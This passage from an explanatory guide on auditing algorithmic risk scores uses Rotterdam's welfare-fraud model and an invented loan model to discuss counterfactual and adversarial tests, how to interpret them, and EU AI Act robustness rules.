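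Rules taken from code and data also leave some unlikely people in the test. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of someone over 60 with a young child. A caseworker could judge whether such a person is a rare case or a mistake. For the loan model, a loan officer could explain how applicants document their time in a job, and a data engineer could explain when the credit bureau updates a balance.

The experts should agree on the rules before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a lender could dismiss an embarrassing altered record as unrealistic after the search finds it. Testing the rules on real records also helps, because a rule that rejects many of them is probably wrong.

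### From sensitivity audit to attack

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. They scored both copies and compared the two scores for each person. They repeated this for other attributes and for combinations of them. They also ran the tests on synthetic records, with mostly similar results.

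The tests did not model an attacker, set a budget or search for the smallest change. They included columns, such as age, that a recipient would struggle to falsify. Most of the published examples also move people up the ranking, while someone hiding fraud would want to move down.

A security audit of the same model would start with people in the top 10 per cent and change only columns they could influence, such as the number of times they had emailed the city. The auditor would search for the smallest valid change that took each person below the cut-off, using an exact search or another method suited to trees, with a query attack as a check. The published results don't show how easy this would have been.

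The city selected people by rank, so whether someone was in the top 10 per cent depended on everyone else's scores. An auditor who tests one record at a time therefore has to fix a cut-off first, and choose it carefully. The journalists took their cut-off from the training data. About half the people in those data had broken a rule, and scores in the data tended to be higher than among recipients in general, so the cut-off was too high for the city as a whole. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the attributes of a migrant mother, 26 per cent scored above this cut-off, but nearly 50 per cent scored above an estimate of the real one.

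### How the Rotterdam score moved

The journalists compared groups as they appeared in the data and then changed one attribute while holding the rest fixed. The two tests can give quite different answers:

| Comparison | Groups as they appear in the data | Only this attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score, compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents' share of high-risk labels, compared with an even share | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (with one child) |
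| Chance of a high-risk label without passing the Dutch language requirement, compared with passing it | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

Most of the excess for parents comes from other columns, such as having been in a relationship. For women, the other columns partly hide the effect of gender. An auditor who only compared groups would overestimate the direct effect of parenthood and underestimate that of gender. But the small direct effect of parenthood doesn't show that the model is fair, because parents still faced more checks, whatever the reason.

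The WIRED article shows how a few changes add up for one person. It starts with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare, ranked 16,815 out of 30,000, and turns him step by step into "Sara", an invented single mother. Anyone ranked above 27,000 is at risk of investigation.

| Change | Places moved | New rank | Rise in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 | 0.41 |
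| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 | 0.45 |
| Struggling to pay bills | **1,959** | **28,717** | **0.48** |

The last column is a recalculation. The city supplied only limited data on its real scores, so the journalists simulated 30,000 scores from a normal distribution with the city's mean and standard deviation. The same distribution converts the ranks back into scores.

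Change in rank is a misleading measure of a column's effect. Financial trouble raised Sara's score the most but moved her the fewest places, because few people have scores near the top. The same rise would have moved the man about 5,300 places from his starting position. An auditor should report the change in score next to the change in rank, and try making the changes in more than one order.

In a second example, the same man becomes "Yusef", a migrant from Iraq. Speaking Arabic but not Dutch moves him up 3,396 places, and sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood adds 5,245. A caseworker's doubt that he will find work adds 3,290 more and takes him past 27,000. A subjective judgment could therefore decide whether the city selected someone.

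The main chart in the article shows 1,000 recipients as dots arranged by score, with a line at the high-risk cut-off. Filled dots represent people who haven't met the language requirement. The journalists sampled equal numbers of people with each characteristic and shifted the scores very slightly to protect identities. Equal numbers make it easy to compare how many dots of each kind lie past the line, but they hide the real sizes of the groups. The chart also doesn't show how small a change would take someone across the line, so an adversarial audit would need a second chart.

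Age had the strongest effect of any single attribute. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with higher scores for younger people. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size as the training data would have included about 880. Learning such a large effect from so few people is a good reason to collect more data before using the model on anyone that young.

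### Testing the explanations

The city's internal evaluation ranked age as the most important column, with nearly three times the impact of the next one. In the journalists' tests, age also mattered more than gender or parenthood, which supports the ranking. However, the ranking alone doesn't show whether being young raises or lowers the score.

The WIRED article also includes a simplified tree in which changing Sara's gender leads to a different set of questions. The drawing helps explain how trees combine columns, but it isn't one of the model's 500 trees, so an auditor couldn't cite it as evidence.

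A good way to test an explanation is to write down what it implies about a new record before scoring that record. In the loan example, utilisation has the largest attribution, so a reader might wrongly predict that paying off the whole balance would secure the loan. Since some models can mislead explainers, the auditor should make these predictions about complete, valid records.

### Manipulation, error or unstable treatment

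An altered record shows that a small difference can reverse a decision, but not why that difference might arise. The refusal at (62, 11, 4) and the approval at (60, 12, 4) could reveal any of three problems:

| Problem | How it could arise | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic manipulation | An applicant pays off 100 and falsely claims a twelfth month in the job | Employers' records contradict the forms, nearly always in the applicant's favour | Verify start dates |
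| Clerical error | The bureau reports an old balance and a clerk enters the wrong month | Mistakes help some applicants and harm others | Correct the source, and let applicants see and dispute their entries |
| Unstable treatment | Two honest applicants differ by two points and one month | Both records are true, and people on either side of the thresholds repay at similar rates | Change the thresholds or the model |

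The direction of the mistakes is evidence of deception but not proof. If 38 of 40 wrong start dates make the job look longer, random typing errors are a poor explanation, but some applicants may have rounded up without meaning to deceive.

Unstable treatment is the hardest problem to establish, because it depends on small differences in repayment. Suppose 8 per cent of borrowers just below 60 per cent utilisation default, compared with 9 per cent of those just above it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 12,000 borrowers on each side. A small lender may never have enough data to justify the threshold or reject it. It could instead ask a loan officer to review applications close to a reversal. It should choose them by their distance to the reversal, because a review of borderline scores would miss this applicant.

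Rotterdam's training data labelled both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes as breaches, so the model couldn't learn to tell them apart. The city told the council that re-examinations mostly uncover errors that need correcting. For those cases, clearer forms might help more than a better risk score.

### Repair, and what followed in Rotterdam

The city had stopped using the model before the journalists received it. In 2021, the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie*, which criticised the city's oversight of its algorithms. The auditors couldn't trace how officials had settled ethical questions about the welfare model, and people invited for a re-examination couldn't find out what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations, and its document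 on governing algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021) cites the report as an important reason for the new rules.

The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the selection of columns four times before it withdrew the model in 2021. In its own tests, it had found bias that it couldn't eliminate. Removing columns often doesn't eliminate bias, because the remaining ones can carry much of the same information. The auditor has to repeat the comparison between groups after each removal.

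The code for Rotterdam's model included a test for whether certain groups appeared too often among the high-risk cases. The city confirmed that it never ran this test, though it said it had run similar ones. An auditor should therefore ask for dated results rather than accept the existence of a test as evidence that it was run. The problem extends beyond Rotterdam. In a later investigation of Amsterdam's system, Lighthouse Reports notes that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

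When the journalists published in March 2023, the city accepted their overall findings and agreed that the language columns were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city was developing a replacement at the time but had paused that work by September. The court of audit later examined the city's algorithms again, and Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch local government, describes the second report as considerably milder. The model was already out of use, so the published tests confirmed and explained its bias but did not cause its withdrawal.

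### What the official rules require

The main European rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state the systems' accuracy.

Article 15 treats mistakes and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include a wrong balance from a credit bureau. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It is unclear whether an applicant who lies on an ordinary form counts as an unauthorised third party, since the lender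 invited the application. Unstable treatment of two honest applicants doesn't clearly fall into either category.

The article doesn't specify a distance, a budget, an attack or a pass mark, and it doesn't require the instructions to state robustness as a number. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

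These duties were due to take effect for credit models on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards. Once the EU publishes those standards in its Official Journal, systems that follow them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

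The new dates are fixed, so lenders can't count on more time if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also describes an exception for older systems. A high-risk system already in use before the deadline falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender could therefore keep a fragile model outside the Act by not changing it, while a major repair after the deadline would bring it under the Act.

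The same amendment matters for charts by group, because an auditor can't compare ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which European law protects as sensitive. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. It permits the processing only where strictly necessary.

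NIST offers its taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidance. An auditor can use its terms to state whether an attack was evasion or poisoning, and what the attacker knew. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides. It doesn't certify a model or set a level of robustness that a lender must reach.

A lender can meet the US duty to explain credit refusals, which Nair and colleagues discuss, without testing the decision. It could cite high utilisation and a short time in the job to the applicant at (62, 11, 4) without discovering that utilisation two points lower and one more month in the job would reverse the refusal.

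### A one-page finding for the loan model

This sample finding covers the four refusals among the ten invented applicants. It treats the start date as unverified and the credit bureau's figures as correct.

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | Applicants can reverse some refusals by overstating their time in the job by one to three months. One of them must also repay 100. |
| Harm | The lender may approve loans that it would refuse if it knew the true start dates. |
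| Rules | M may rise by up to 7 whole months. U may fall by up to 6 whole points, but only through a real repayment that also lowers the balance. Q stays fixed. The budget is 0.3 standard deviations per column. |
| Search | Exhaustive. Seven values of U and eight of M give 56 records per applicant, or 224 in total. |
| Result | Two of the four refusals reverse, both for applicants under 25. (62, 11, 4) becomes (60, 12, 4), and the score falls from 1.5 to −0.3. (55, 9, 4) becomes (55, 12, 4), and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.3. |
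| Repair | Verify the start date before scoring the application. |
| Retest | With M fixed at its true value, the same search finds no reversals. |

In the chart, each square is one refused applicant, and a filled square is a refusal that the search reversed.

| Budget (standard deviations) | Under 25 | 25 or over | All four, with start dates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | □□ | □□ | □□□□ |
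| 0.10 | ■□ | □□ | □□□□ |
| 0.125 | ■■ | □□ | □□□□ |
| 0.30 | ■■ | □□ | □□□□ |

**Limits.** Four refusals are too few to estimate how often this would happen among real applicants, or to conclude that the model treats young people worse. The search shows that a false start date would work, but not whether anyone has submitted one. It doesn't cover changes above 0.3 standard deviations or mistakes in the bureau's figures. Verification leaves the 12-month threshold in place, so an honest applicant with 11 months in the job can still be refused a loan they would have got a month later.
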